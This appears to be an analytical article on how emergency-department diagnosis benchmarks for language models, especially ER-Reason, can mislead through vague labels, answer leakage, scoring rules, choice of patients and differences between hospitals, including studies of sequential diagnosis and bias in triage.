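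Some of those surplus warnings would lead to unnecessary scans. Others may match what a good emergency doctor would have suspected before the tests came back, and the labels can't distinguish the two. The trained model's lack of warnings is also partly defensible, since it found 85% of the dangerous conditions when the record contained direct evidence for them. But patients need someone to raise a dangerous possibility before there is proof, and as Li and colleagues point out, training a model on recorded diagnoses rewards it for not warning until the proof exists.

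### Repeating the complaint

Symptom-level labels may also allow a shortcut in ER-Reason. The published prompt gives the model the patient's chief complaint, in standard wording, on a line of its own. Molina and colleagues describe redacting the doctor's note, but not the complaint. If the complaint is "chest pain" and the label is "chest pain, unspecified", a model that knows the coding system can answer correctly by giving the code for the complaint, without using the note.

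The redaction could even make the diagnosis easier to guess. If the recorded diagnosis is "chest pain", the software replaces those words throughout the note with a marker for a redacted diagnosis. Notes usually begin with the reason for the visit, so the marker would appear where the complaint belongs. A model could then work out that the complaint and the diagnosis are the same.

All this is an inference from the prompt. Molina and colleagues don't report how often the complaint and the label coincide, or how a model scores with the complaint alone. Anyone with access to the data could easily measure both. Scoring a program that only converts each complaint into its nearest ICD-10 code would show how many points the shortcut earns. Running a model with and without the complaint line would show how much the model relies on the complaint, although the complaint would also have to be removed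 from the note.

EarlyDx provides the closest available evidence. When Li and colleagues gave their trained model only the chief complaint and basic facts such as age and sex, its F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so it kept two-thirds of its score without any test results. They had already removed symptom codes from the labels, so the model can't have reached 0.34 by repeating symptoms.

Some of that score reflects legitimate reasoning, since a complaint does make certain diseases more likely, but some comes from complaints that reveal the diagnosis. In one printed example, a 60-year-old man's complaint is "SAH, Transfer". SAH stands for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, which is also his recorded diagnosis. Another hospital had presumably found the bleed before transferring him.

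Li and colleagues also examined how much models depend on the input naming the diagnosis. About 43% of the supported diagnoses appeared there word for word. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses that the input didn't name. The clinician found 45% and 48%, respectively. This suggests that the models relied much more on wording than the clinician did, which makes it more plausible that they would also use a complaint that matches the label.

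In ER-Reason, though, the stronger models may gain little from the shortcut of answering with a symptom, because they often name a specific cause when the label gives only a symptom. Vague labels can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which kind of answer the model tends to give. GPT-5.4 got only 42.2% even after Cao and colleagues filtered out symptom-level labels. Vague labels may not have been the main obstacle, or the filter may have removed cases the model would have got right by naming the symptom, along with cases that would have unfairly penalized it for naming a cause.

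### Removing the vague cases

Cao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both chose the obvious remedy of dropping symptom-level labels. This tests more cleanly whether a model can recognize a disease, but it also removes patients like Allen, who are a large part of an emergency department's work. If every case in a benchmark has a disease as its answer, a model never gets credit for recognizing when to stop looking for one. A model that always named a disease could do well on such a benchmark but lead to scans for many healthy people in practice.

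The filters can remove important cases too. Li and colleagues excluded the whole R chapter, which includes cardiogenic shock, and diagnoses whose titles mark them as "not otherwise specified". Some of these, like the young woman's kidney infection, are specific enough for a doctor to begin treatment. A better filter would keep diagnoses that are specific enough to determine the next step in care, but a doctor would have to read each case to apply it.

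The choice of cases can also change which system looks better. A 2026 preprint by Feng, Jiao and colleagues studied teams of language models that work on a case together. On curated cases, selected or written up for testing, the teams' differential diagnoses included the right answer more often, but the teams did worse at matching emergency doctors' working labels.

A plausible explanation for the teams' lower score is that several models together suggest more conditions than a single model does. This helps when a test gives credit for the right disease anywhere on a list, but much less when the reference answer is a single phrase that a busy doctor chose at the end of a visit. Discussion may even push a team away from "chest pain, unspecified" towards a more specific diagnosis. If so, the lower score wouldn't show that the teams were less safe, since a longer list might have included Baker's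 heart attack.

Agent systems may have only a small advantage over plain language models, even on other kinds of test. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* compared the two on simulated consultations and difficult medical questions, and found that the agent systems brought only marginal gains in accuracy.

A benchmark can also keep the uncertain cases and reward a model for naming the danger. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models recognize when a case needs urgent attention. A warning counts only if it names a dangerous condition, and in a serious case the condition must be one the benchmark accepts for that patient. A model that flags every patient with the same code scores zero. If Baker were a case in such a benchmark, "possible heart attack" could earn full credit, but "chest pain, unspecified" would not.

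## How do scoring rules decide that a diagnosis is correct?

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether a model's answer counts as the same diagnosis as the reference label. For emergency cases, researchers have matched exact ICD-10 codes, matched broader clinical categories, or had another language model or doctors grade the answers. The same answer is often correct under one rule and wrong under another, and some rules reject answers that would have led to the right treatment.

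### One heart attack, four answers

Baker, the man who went home after a single troponin test, comes back by ambulance that night. His troponin has risen, but his ECG doesn't show the pattern of a blocked coronary artery. The doctor records a non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI), which is a heart attack without that pattern. Its ICD-10 code, I21.4, becomes the reference label.

Suppose four models read his notes. One answers with a near-synonym, "acute myocardial infarction, unspecified" (I21.9). Another gives a broader category, "acute coronary syndrome" (I24.9). A third repeats his symptom, "chest pain, unspecified" (R07.9). A fourth names a more dangerous condition, aortic dissection (I71.00).

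Exact matching compares the model's code with the recorded code, character by character. All four answers are marked wrong, including the one that only leaves out the type of heart attack.

Category matching compares the codes' CCSR categories. I21.4 and I21.9 both fall under acute myocardial infarction, so the near-synonym now counts as correct. Acute coronary syndrome falls under coronary atherosclerosis and other heart disease, chest pain under nonspecific chest pain, and the torn aorta under arterial dissections, so those answers still count as wrong. These assignments are based on the categories' titles, so anyone reusing the example should check them against the official mapping table.

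A program can prompt an LLM judge to compare the wording of the model's answer with the label and reply yes or no to whether they match. If the label is NSTEMI, the judge would very probably accept a near-synonym and reject a symptom or aortic dissection. It might accept or reject "acute coronary syndrome", which covers NSTEMI and other conditions. The verdict may depend on what the prompt says about answers that are broader or narrower than the label.

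Doctors can give partial credit and grade a whole differential diagnosis. Suppose their scale gives a list 5 points if it contains the recorded diagnosis, 3 if its closest entry would still lead to the right treatment, 1 if its closest entry is only loosely related, and 0 otherwise. The table treats each model's answer as a list with one diagnosis.

| Answer | Exact code | CCSR category | LLM judge | Doctors' grade | Effect on Baker's care |
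|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myocardial infarction, unspecified | Wrong | Correct | Correct | 3 to 5 | None |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Wrong | Wrong | Either | 3 | None at first |
| Chest pain, unspecified | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | He could go home untreated |
| Aortic dissection | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 or 1 | Urgent scan, and blood thinners delayed |

Either "acute myocardial infarction" or "acute coronary syndrome" would get Baker a monitored bed, anti-clotting drugs and a cardiologist, and his ECG would show which kind of heart attack he was having. Yet category matching accepts the first diagnosis and rejects the second. It would also accept "ST-elevation myocardial infarction", the kind with the blocked-artery pattern, although a team that believed that diagnosis would rush him to have an artery reopened.

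The answers "chest pain" and "dissection" are equally wrong under the first three rules, but they would affect Baker very differently. Doctors who accepted "chest pain" could send him home a second time, while those who suspected dissection would order a scan and delay his heart treatment until it came back clear.

When a whole list is graded, "muscle strain, acid reflux, panic attack, heart attack" could earn full marks for a patient having a heart attack, even if a busy doctor would pay little attention to the last entry. Doctors also disagree about grades. According to Molina and colleagues, two doctors who graded differentials from real emergency notes for Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 study in *Science* gave the same score only 54% of the time. Their kappa was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

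### Codes and categories

The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. In the main results from Molina and colleagues, o4-mini matched the exact code in 35.44% of visits and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 34.76%, a difference well within sampling error. By CCSR category, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.65% and o4-mini 36.74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong codes were evidently more likely than o4-mini's to be in the right clinical group.

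One result suggests that converting codes to categories loses some correct answers. With step-back prompting, a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B, matched the exact code in 3.71% of visits and the category in 3.52%. Two identical codes must belong to the same category, so the category score should never be lower. Some codes may have had no entry in the lookup table, or the two scores may cover slightly different visits. The loss is small here, but a much larger loss of the same kind made the older HCC measure unusable.

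Molina and colleagues define their 87% "workflow accuracy" in two ways. In the table's caption, a patient counts as correct when the model got both the disposition and the diagnosis right, but elsewhere they describe the figure as agreement on acuity and disposition. The group contains all 2,258 patients the hospital admitted from ESI levels 1 to 3, so a program that always answered "Admit" would get every disposition right. Under the caption's definition, a score of 87.42% would mean 1,974 correct diagnoses, but GPT-5.2 matched the CCSR category only about 1,720 times in the entire benchmark. Molina and colleagues must therefore have applied a looser test to the diagnosis, or none at all.

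### What the judge has to decide

Shen and colleagues instructed their judge, gpt-5.4-mini, to accept synonyms, abbreviations, differences in wording and "clinically equivalent specificity". In their printed example, it accepts "acute decompensated heart failure" as a match for "acute congestive heart failure", which few doctors would dispute.

They could have used the benchmark's own evaluator instead, which relies on an official crosswalk, a table for converting between diagnosis names, codes and groups. It reports seven measures, including word overlap, body system, ICD code and hierarchical condition category (HCC). Some of these would give credit for dangerous confusions. "Acute pulmonary embolism" and "acute pulmonary oedema" share two of their three words, for an F1 score of 0.67, but the first is a clot that needs blood thinners and the second is fluid in the lungs. Matching by body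 system is even looser, since heart attacks and varicose veins both belong to the circulatory system. A judge is a reasonable choice for a test that allows free text.

The judge prompts in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* and in the paper by Cao and colleagues contain two diagnoses and nothing about the patient. The judge therefore cannot take into account that Baker's ECG has already established the type of heart attack, or that a vague answer would have sent him home.

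The two prompts also set different standards for a correct diagnosis. The counterfactual paper's prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the predicted diagnosis is correct, with no guidance on how close it has to be. In Cao and colleagues' prompt, the question is whether both diagnoses fall in the same three-character ICD-10 category. By that standard, acute coronary syndrome (I24) does not match NSTEMI (I21), but ST-elevation myocardial infarction, also I21, does.

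It isn't clear whether Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the scores that Cao and colleagues published. In their main text, they say they compared codes directly and counted any answer without a code as wrong, but in an appendix they say the model judged whether the diagnoses matched. A correct answer of "appendicitis" with no code would be marked wrong under the first method and right under the second.

Converting labels to codes can also produce reference answers that no doctor would give. In a benchmark of published case reports, for example, the diagnosis for a man with a painful swelling on his palate became "Other disorders of nerve roots and plexuses". A model therefore gets credit for predicting how the disease is coded, as well as for recognizing it.

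### Hard cases or hard-to-match labels?

The scores that Shen and colleagues report on four benchmarks help to separate hard cases from hard-to-match labels.

| Model | MedQA (exam questions) | MedCaseReasoning (case reports) | MIMIC-CDM-FI (four abdominal diseases) | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88.92% | 52.51% | 90.10% | 24.00% |
| GPT-5.0 | 87.43% | 54.96% | 85.10% | 33.70% |
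| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.08% | 40.02% | 81.60% | 34.30% |
| Llama-Aloe-Beta-8B | 64.65% | 21.18% | 80.80% | 29.10% |
| BioMistral-7B | 45.80% | 17.28% | 35.60% | 24.80% |

DeepSeek-V4 scored 66 points lower on ER-Reason than on the abdominal cases, and part of that gap is surely because ER-Reason is harder. Each exam question offers five answers, so guessing scores about 20%. The abdominal test gives the model scan reports from 250 patients with each of four diseases: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, pancreatitis and diverticulitis. A program that always answered "appendicitis" would score 25%. Emergency patients can have almost any condition, and nobody has selected them for having a clear answer.

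Difficulty can't fully explain the ER-Reason scores. If ER-Reason were simply a harder test of the same skill, stronger models should still score higher. But BioMistral-7B, a small medical model that recognized barely a third of the abdominal cases, scored about the same on ER-Reason as DeepSeek-V4, which recognized nine in ten. Llama-Aloe-Beta-8B, another small medical model, scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4. Something other than medical knowledge must be lowering DeepSeek-V4's score, and the wording of its answers is a likely cause.

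The case reports support the same conclusion. They describe unusual diseases and require free-text answers, which the same judge model scored, yet DeepSeek-V4 got more than half of the cases right. This comparison is weaker than it appears because case reports are tidy, contain the clues needed for the answer, and circulate online, where models may have read them.

Technical settings also make the table harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. On MedQA, they asked models to reason before choosing an option, so a model that reached the limit before answering would probably have been marked wrong. This might explain Claude Haiku 4.5's strangely low MedQA score. The limit probably matters less on ER-Reason, where the prompt asks for a diagnosis without an explanation.

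*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* provides the best evidence about wording. In one experiment, models were given five solved cases before each new one. On ER-Reason, this raised the small model MedGemma's score from 16.3% to 25.4%. On the case reports, it lowered the score from 18.0% to 15.3%, and on the abdominal cases it made almost no difference. The paper's explanation for the gain is that the examples show the model that the expected answer is often only a symptom. Five examples are too few to teach it much emergency medicine. DeepSeek-R1 didn't benefit from the examples.

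Cao and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often labels and answers differ only in coding. They sorted the 749 errors that their system made with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four benchmarks. In 60.9% of them, the right ICD-10 category was missing from the model's list of five candidates. In 74.8% of those cases, or about 46% of all errors, the list contained a clinically related diagnosis from a different category.

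That figure calls for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified its own system's errors and might well have counted too many as related. By the published accuracies, only about 178 of the 749 errors came from ER-Reason, and most of the others came from case reports. "Clinically related" also doesn't mean harmless, since a heart attack is related to both unstable angina and a torn aorta. Cao and colleagues had already removed symptom-level labels, so the analysis leaves out the mismatch that probably matters most in the full benchmark.

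Label matching therefore explains a substantial part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. Real errors remain, since GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the ER-Reason cases when symptom labels were removed and only a broad category was required.

### Four tests under one name

Four groups of researchers have published diagnosis scores for ER-Reason since the start of 2026, and each ran what amounts to a different test.

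| Source | Cases | What the model read | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and colleagues | Nearly 4,000 | Emergency note without its conclusion, and the latest discharge summary | Same ICD-10 code, or same CCSR category |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,000 | Current presentation and a set of clinical notes | gpt-5.4-mini finds the same meaning |
| *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* | 80, or 50 for large models | A summary written by GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 answers "yes" |
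| Cao and colleagues | 360, all with a disease as the label | Patient details and the emergency record | Same three-character ICD-10 category |

Molina and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 matched the exact code in 29.59% of visits. In the counterfactual paper, it scored 14.0% with a plain prompt, even though that paper's scoring rule was more lenient because a judge can accept a paraphrase that exact matching would reject.

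The instructions are one likely reason. Molina and colleagues' prompt gives "Pneumonia, unspecified" as a sample answer, which indicates that official, unspecific phrases are acceptable. The counterfactual paper's prompt asks for "just the name of the disease/entity", so a model that follows it is less likely to answer "chest pain".

The input also differs. For the counterfactual paper, GPT-5 shortened the average case from 1,830 tokens to 647. It was instructed to write a teaching case using only facts known before the doctors had a working differential. For a patient like Allen, such a summary might leave out the second troponin result, which made it safe to send him home and justified the label.

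With only 50 cases, a score of 14% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The researchers ran every model three times, which evens out the randomness in its answers but doesn't add patients. They justify using GPT-4.1 as the judge by citing its agreement with experts on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, but grading those conversations is quite different from deciding whether two diagnoses match.

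Comparing two ER-Reason scores is informative only if the cases, notes, instructions and scoring rule were the same. Hospital staff who read "29.59%" in one paper and "14.0%" in another could easily conclude that the model had got worse, even if only the test conditions differed.

### Scoring what happens next

Exact matching and category matching give the same score if the model's answer and the label are swapped, but the two errors can do very different amounts of harm. If a patient is having a heart attack and the model's diagnosis is aortic dissection, the patient gets an unnecessary scan and treatment starts late. If the patient has a dissection and the model's diagnosis is a heart attack, the drugs given for a heart attack may kill them. A scoring rule that reflects clinical consequences has to penalize the second error far more heavily.

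One way to do this is to score the care that an answer would lead to:

penalty = expected harm from acting on the answer − expected harm from the best care possible with the same information

This rule would not penalize a model for answering "acute coronary syndrome" in Baker's first hour back in the department, because the treatment is the same. It would heavily penalize "chest pain, unspecified" if that answer led to Baker's discharge, but would not penalize it for Allen after two normal troponin tests. The formula also counts unnecessary scans and admissions as harm, because otherwise a model would score best by answering "heart attack" for everyone with chest pain.

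To judge what a doctor would have done with a model's answer, a scorer has to read the notes as well as the label and work out what the staff knew at that point in the visit. The judgment depends on the hospital, and reasonable doctors will disagree about it, as they do when grading a differential diagnosis. Several doctors would have to score each case independently, and the benchmark should publish how often they disagreed.

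Doing this for 4,000 visits would be very expensive, but a few hundred would be enough to test the cheaper rules. If doctors found that most answers marked wrong would have led to the same care, the benchmark's scores would be too low. They might also find answers marked correct that would have led doctors to send someone like Baker home.

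## Would the score hold with less information, other patients and other hospitals?

Even if doctors graded every ER-Reason answer by its effect on the patient, the score would apply only to a model reading nearly finished notes about people who already had a hospital record in San Francisco. Another hospital that wants to use a model has different patients, and it may want an answer before anyone has ordered a test.

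### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is how well a result holds for other people, places and times. A written quiz on road signs has weak construct validity as a test of driving. A road test in a quiet village has stronger construct validity, but its external validity is limited if people who pass it struggle in a city at rush hour.

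*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks should face the same checks as psychological tests. Their example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists have checked whether its scores agree with other clinical measures of depression, whether its questions cover the whole illness or mainly a few symptoms, and whether people's scores differ because of depression or something else.

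Alaa and colleagues ran similar checks on MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions. For each question, they took the correct answer, which was always a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten real patients whose doctors had included it in their plans. If MedQA measures usable medical knowledge, a model that answers a question correctly should usually be right about the matching patients too.

| Model | MedQA | Real patients | Real patients, after a correct exam answer | Real patients, after a wrong exam answer (calculated) |
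|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

The last column follows from the other three. GPT-4's exam answers were almost useless for predicting how it would do on the matching patients, since it did about equally well on them whether it had got the question right or wrong. For PMY MedLlama and Orpomed, a correct exam answer was a fairly good sign that the model would do well on the matching patients, so Alaa and colleagues go too far in drawing a similar conclusion about the models in general.

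The exam was much less useful for choosing a model. The seven models' rankings on MedQA were essentially unrelated to their rankings on real patients. Llama 3 ranked second to last on the exam but first on the patients. The experiment is rough, because part of GPT-4's low score comes from not answering many of the real cases, and because two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common. The models are also old, but a hospital could repeat the procedure with any model and any benchmark.

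Several of the same researchers later built ER-Reason, which uses real notes and so avoids the most obvious weakness of exam questions. But these notes still contain the results of decisions that clinicians had already made.

### Who chose the tests?

In ER-Reason's diagnosis task, a doctor has already chosen the tests. In the disposition task, the model has even more information when it chooses between admission and discharge. In the 2026 version, Molina and colleagues include the doctor's recorded diagnosis in the prompt, along with the note. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the best score, 71.5%, compared with about 58% for a program that always answers "Admit". We shouldn't expect the same score from a model that has only the information available when the patient arrives.

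To find out whether a model can choose the tests itself, researchers have to withhold each result until the model requests it. Many have used MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with acute abdominal pain. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Hager and colleagues made the dataset widely known. Alaa and colleagues cite that study as evidence that irrelevant material distracts language models. The models of that time have long been superseded, but researchers still use the dataset.

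Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used it to split diagnosis into three jobs. The first was to request examinations, blood tests and scans, with a separate model looking up only what was requested. The second was to classify each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and the third was to produce a ranked list of diagnoses. In some systems a single model did all three jobs, and in others three models shared them.

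Bedi and colleagues first tested eight models on half of the patients and picked the best one for each job. GPT-4o requested tests most efficiently, GPT-4.1 classified laboratory values most accurately, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the best diagnoses. They then tested these three as a "Best of Breed" team on the other 1,190 patients. The team named the right disease in 67.7% of cases, while a top team assembled without this selection reached 77.4%. The Best of Breed team therefore misdiagnosed about 115 more patients.

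The measure of efficient testing may explain part of this. It divided the share of guideline-recommended categories that a model covered by the number of tests it requested, so it favoured short lists. GPT-4o scored highest with about six tests per patient, covering 64% of the recommended categories. That may have been too little information for a different model to work with, although Bedi and colleagues attribute the result more generally to poor information flow and compatibility between the models. Across all 34 systems, efficiency in requesting tests was unrelated to diagnostic accuracy.

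So good scores on separate tasks don't guarantee that the whole system will work well in a hospital. A model could do well on ER-Reason's diagnosis task, where a doctor has supplied the evidence, but do badly when another program or a hurried nurse supplies it.

Diagnosing a patient is probably also harder when a model has to request tests than when it is given the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best single model in the first half of the experiment, scored 78% when it had to request its own tests. Shen and colleagues gave five models the scan reports for similar patients, and four of the models scored between 81% and 90%. The models and the mix of diseases were different, so the gap is only suggestive. Neither study included anyone like Allen, whose chest pain nobody could explain, because every patient had one of the same four abdominal diseases.

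### The first day and the whole stay

A simpler approach is to give a model a patient's early record and then the complete one. Zheng, Lin and colleagues did this in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), with 184 patients in the emergency intensive care unit of a hospital in Shenzhen, China. The early record covered the emergency department and the first 24 hours in the unit. The complete record ran until discharge and included later pathology reports, surgical records and specialists' notes, with explicit diagnoses removed.

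| Model | First-day record | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 (trained for critical care) | 68.5% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% |

All four models did slightly worse with the complete record than with the first-day record, though none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't show that models need little information, because the correct answers changed too. Three senior intensive-care doctors set one reference diagnosis from the first-day record and another from the complete record. If they could tell from the first-day record only that a patient had septic shock, "septic shock" was the correct first-day answer, even if a culture later identified the infection behind it. The first-day scores therefore measure how often a model agreed with doctors who had the same limited information, not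 how often it predicted the final diagnosis.

That is a fair way to judge a model, because it isn't penalized for missing what couldn't be inferred from the record. But to measure how missing information affects the score, researchers have to keep the reference answers fixed while they shorten the record, as Li and colleagues did when they cut EarlyDx records to the complaint and basic facts.

A first-day intensive care record also contains more information than a typical emergency department record, including blood gases, scans, an ECG and a full examination. Zheng and colleagues left out patients who died or were transferred within 24 hours, and those whose diagnosis specialists still disagreed on after discussing it. These are some of the patients for whom an early second opinion would matter most.

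The absolute scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. GPT-5.1 got 109 of the 184 final diagnoses right, but for 78 of those the researchers accepted equivalent wording instead of a matching code. Strict matching would leave 31 correct, or 17%. Zheng and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order under the strict rule, but by their own counts GPT-5.1 would drop from second place to last.

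### A patient who answers questions

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tests whether a system can choose which evidence to gather. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts each case with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the complete case. It reveals a finding only when the system asks for it, and refuses vague requests.

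Published cases don't contain the result of every test someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied that missing results were not available, but this revealed which tests were not part of the route to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, including some with real results and some with invented ones. They flagged eight as possible problems and judged that none had revealed the diagnosis.

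Their own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three likely conditions, and the second picks the tests that best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more means that treatment would remain largely unchanged, and the diagnosis counts as correct.

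| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The o3 model alone and MAI-DxO reached nearly the same accuracy, but o3's diagnostic costs were more than three times as high. A benchmark that supplies a finished note would give them almost equal scores and would not measure this difference, which could mean extra scans, biopsies and waiting for patients.

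The journal version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports its main result as more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, while doctors diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On records of American patients admitted through emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

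These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than interpret a finished workup, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in an emergency department. The journal's editors choose cases because they are instructive, and each one ends with a named disease. The opening sentences also give the model some help. One example mentions a man's fever and breathing trouble, along with shadows on his lung images and an abnormally high red-cell measurement. Somebody had already ordered those tests, and the people who wrote the summary knew how the case ended.

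Another difficulty is that the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents missing results. Suppose Baker, whose first troponin test was normal because it came too early to show his heart attack, were a case in this benchmark, and the published account didn't mention the test. A Gatekeeper asked for his troponin might well produce a raised value, because that fits a heart attack. Early, misleading results like his are among the main reasons emergency diagnosis is dangerous, and inventing results that fit the diagnosis could remove them from the benchmark.

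The simulated patient also doesn't get worse while waiting for a result. Nori and colleagues use dollar cost to represent delay and discomfort as well as expense. That is reasonable for a ward patient with an unexplained fever, but for a man with a torn aorta, a cheap test that takes two hours may be the worst choice.

### Who is missing from ER-Reason?

The score also depends on which patients the benchmark includes. Molina and colleagues used only patients aged 18 to 85 who had an earlier discharge summary and a specified diagnosis. These rules leave out many people in an ordinary waiting room. A healthy 30-year-old on a first visit wouldn't qualify, nor would a tourist or someone whose records are all at another hospital. Allen would be excluded if he had never been in hospital before. The rules also exclude children and people over 85, who often have unusual symptoms.

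The resulting group is sicker than typical emergency patients. The hospital admitted 58% of them, while across the United States well under one in five emergency visits usually end in admission. Staff rated only 151 of the 3,970 visits ESI 4 or 5, the two least urgent levels, so twisted ankles, sore throats and small cuts are almost absent.

A model might score higher or lower in an ordinary department. Simple cases there, such as a broken wrist, are easier to diagnose than a fever in someone with cancer and a transplanted kidney. But ordinary departments probably have more patients who go home without a named disease, and the model would have no earlier discharge summary recording that a breathless woman has heart failure. Anyone with the data could measure the effect of removing that summary from the prompt, but Molina and colleagues report no such test.

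The effect of the patient mix is easier to estimate for the decision to admit or discharge. Molina and colleagues' 87% "workflow accuracy" covers only patients the hospital admitted, and they report a second figure for less urgent patients it sent home. Both figures seem to reflect mainly whether the model predicted the right destination. The table below combines the two groups, first in the benchmark's proportions and then in those of a hypothetical department that admits 15% of its patients.

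| Model | Admitted patients | Patients sent home | Benchmark's mix (69% admitted) | 15% admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4% | 37.0% | 71.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 80.3% | 51.7% | 71.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.9% | 27.9% | 67.7% | 36.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Thinking are nearly tied on the benchmark's patients but 11 points apart in the imaginary department. The calculation assumes that each model would do as well on admitted patients and on discharged patients there as it did in San Francisco. That assumption is doubtful, but the calculation shows how much a score can depend on the choice of patients.

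The analysis behind that table also leaves out 434 patients whom staff had rated ESI 1 or 2 and later sent home. Allen, who was rated level 2 for his chest pain and then discharged, would be in this group. It includes about a quarter of the most urgent patients, for whom an unnecessary admission wastes a bed and a mistaken discharge can be fatal.

### Other hospitals

Hospitals differ not only in their patients but also in how their doctors write notes, which tests they order and when they admit patients. Doctors at a large academic centre can call a specialist at night, while those at a rural hospital may have to send the patient elsewhere.

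*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and digital triage published up to the end of 2025. Four studies of adults measured how well a system separated patients who later deteriorated or needed critical care from the others. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.874, but the studies varied so much that the AUC expected in a new setting ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. The review also found that few systems had been properly tested outside the place where they were built.

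The Shenzhen study suggests that the best choice of model could depend on which patients a hospital treats. Qiyuan, the specialist model, correctly diagnosed 64% of the patients with severe pneumonia, compared with 39% for GPT-5.1. For sepsis, Qiyuan scored 44% and GPT-5.1 scored 59%. Each group had fewer than 40 patients, so these differences may be partly luck. If they are real, a unit that treats more sepsis should prefer GPT-5.1, even though it came second overall.

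However, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested several approaches to emergency triage on shifted data and on records with missing information, and found that language models held up better than the alternatives. This is plausible because an older prediction program may fail when a hospital uses a different field name or leaves out a blood pressure, while a language model can usually still interpret the text. But the same flexibility means that irrelevant wording can affect a language model's answer.

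### One detail in the record

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested how much such words matter. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open models which patient should come first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). With only neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate.

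The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted the choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this harmful shift occurred in every model and at both hospitals. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies shifted the choice away from the patient in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

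The wording mattered as well as the topic. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" did less damage than "17 visits in the past 12 months". Across the pairs of phrases, the stigmatizing version was worse by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the two phrases in a pair don't always mean the same thing. Another pair UT Southwestern gives is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A doctor would want to know which was true, because someone who injected heroin that day has different risks. The heroin detail should, if anything, make a model's answer more cautious.

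The 9.4% and 9.5% figures are the highest in the study, and they apply only to patients with such a detail in their records. The models also compared two patients at a time, which is easier than ordering a full waiting room. One strength of the study is that, unlike most tests of bias, it judged the models by what happened to the patients. It counted a change as harmful if it put a patient who got worse behind one who did not.

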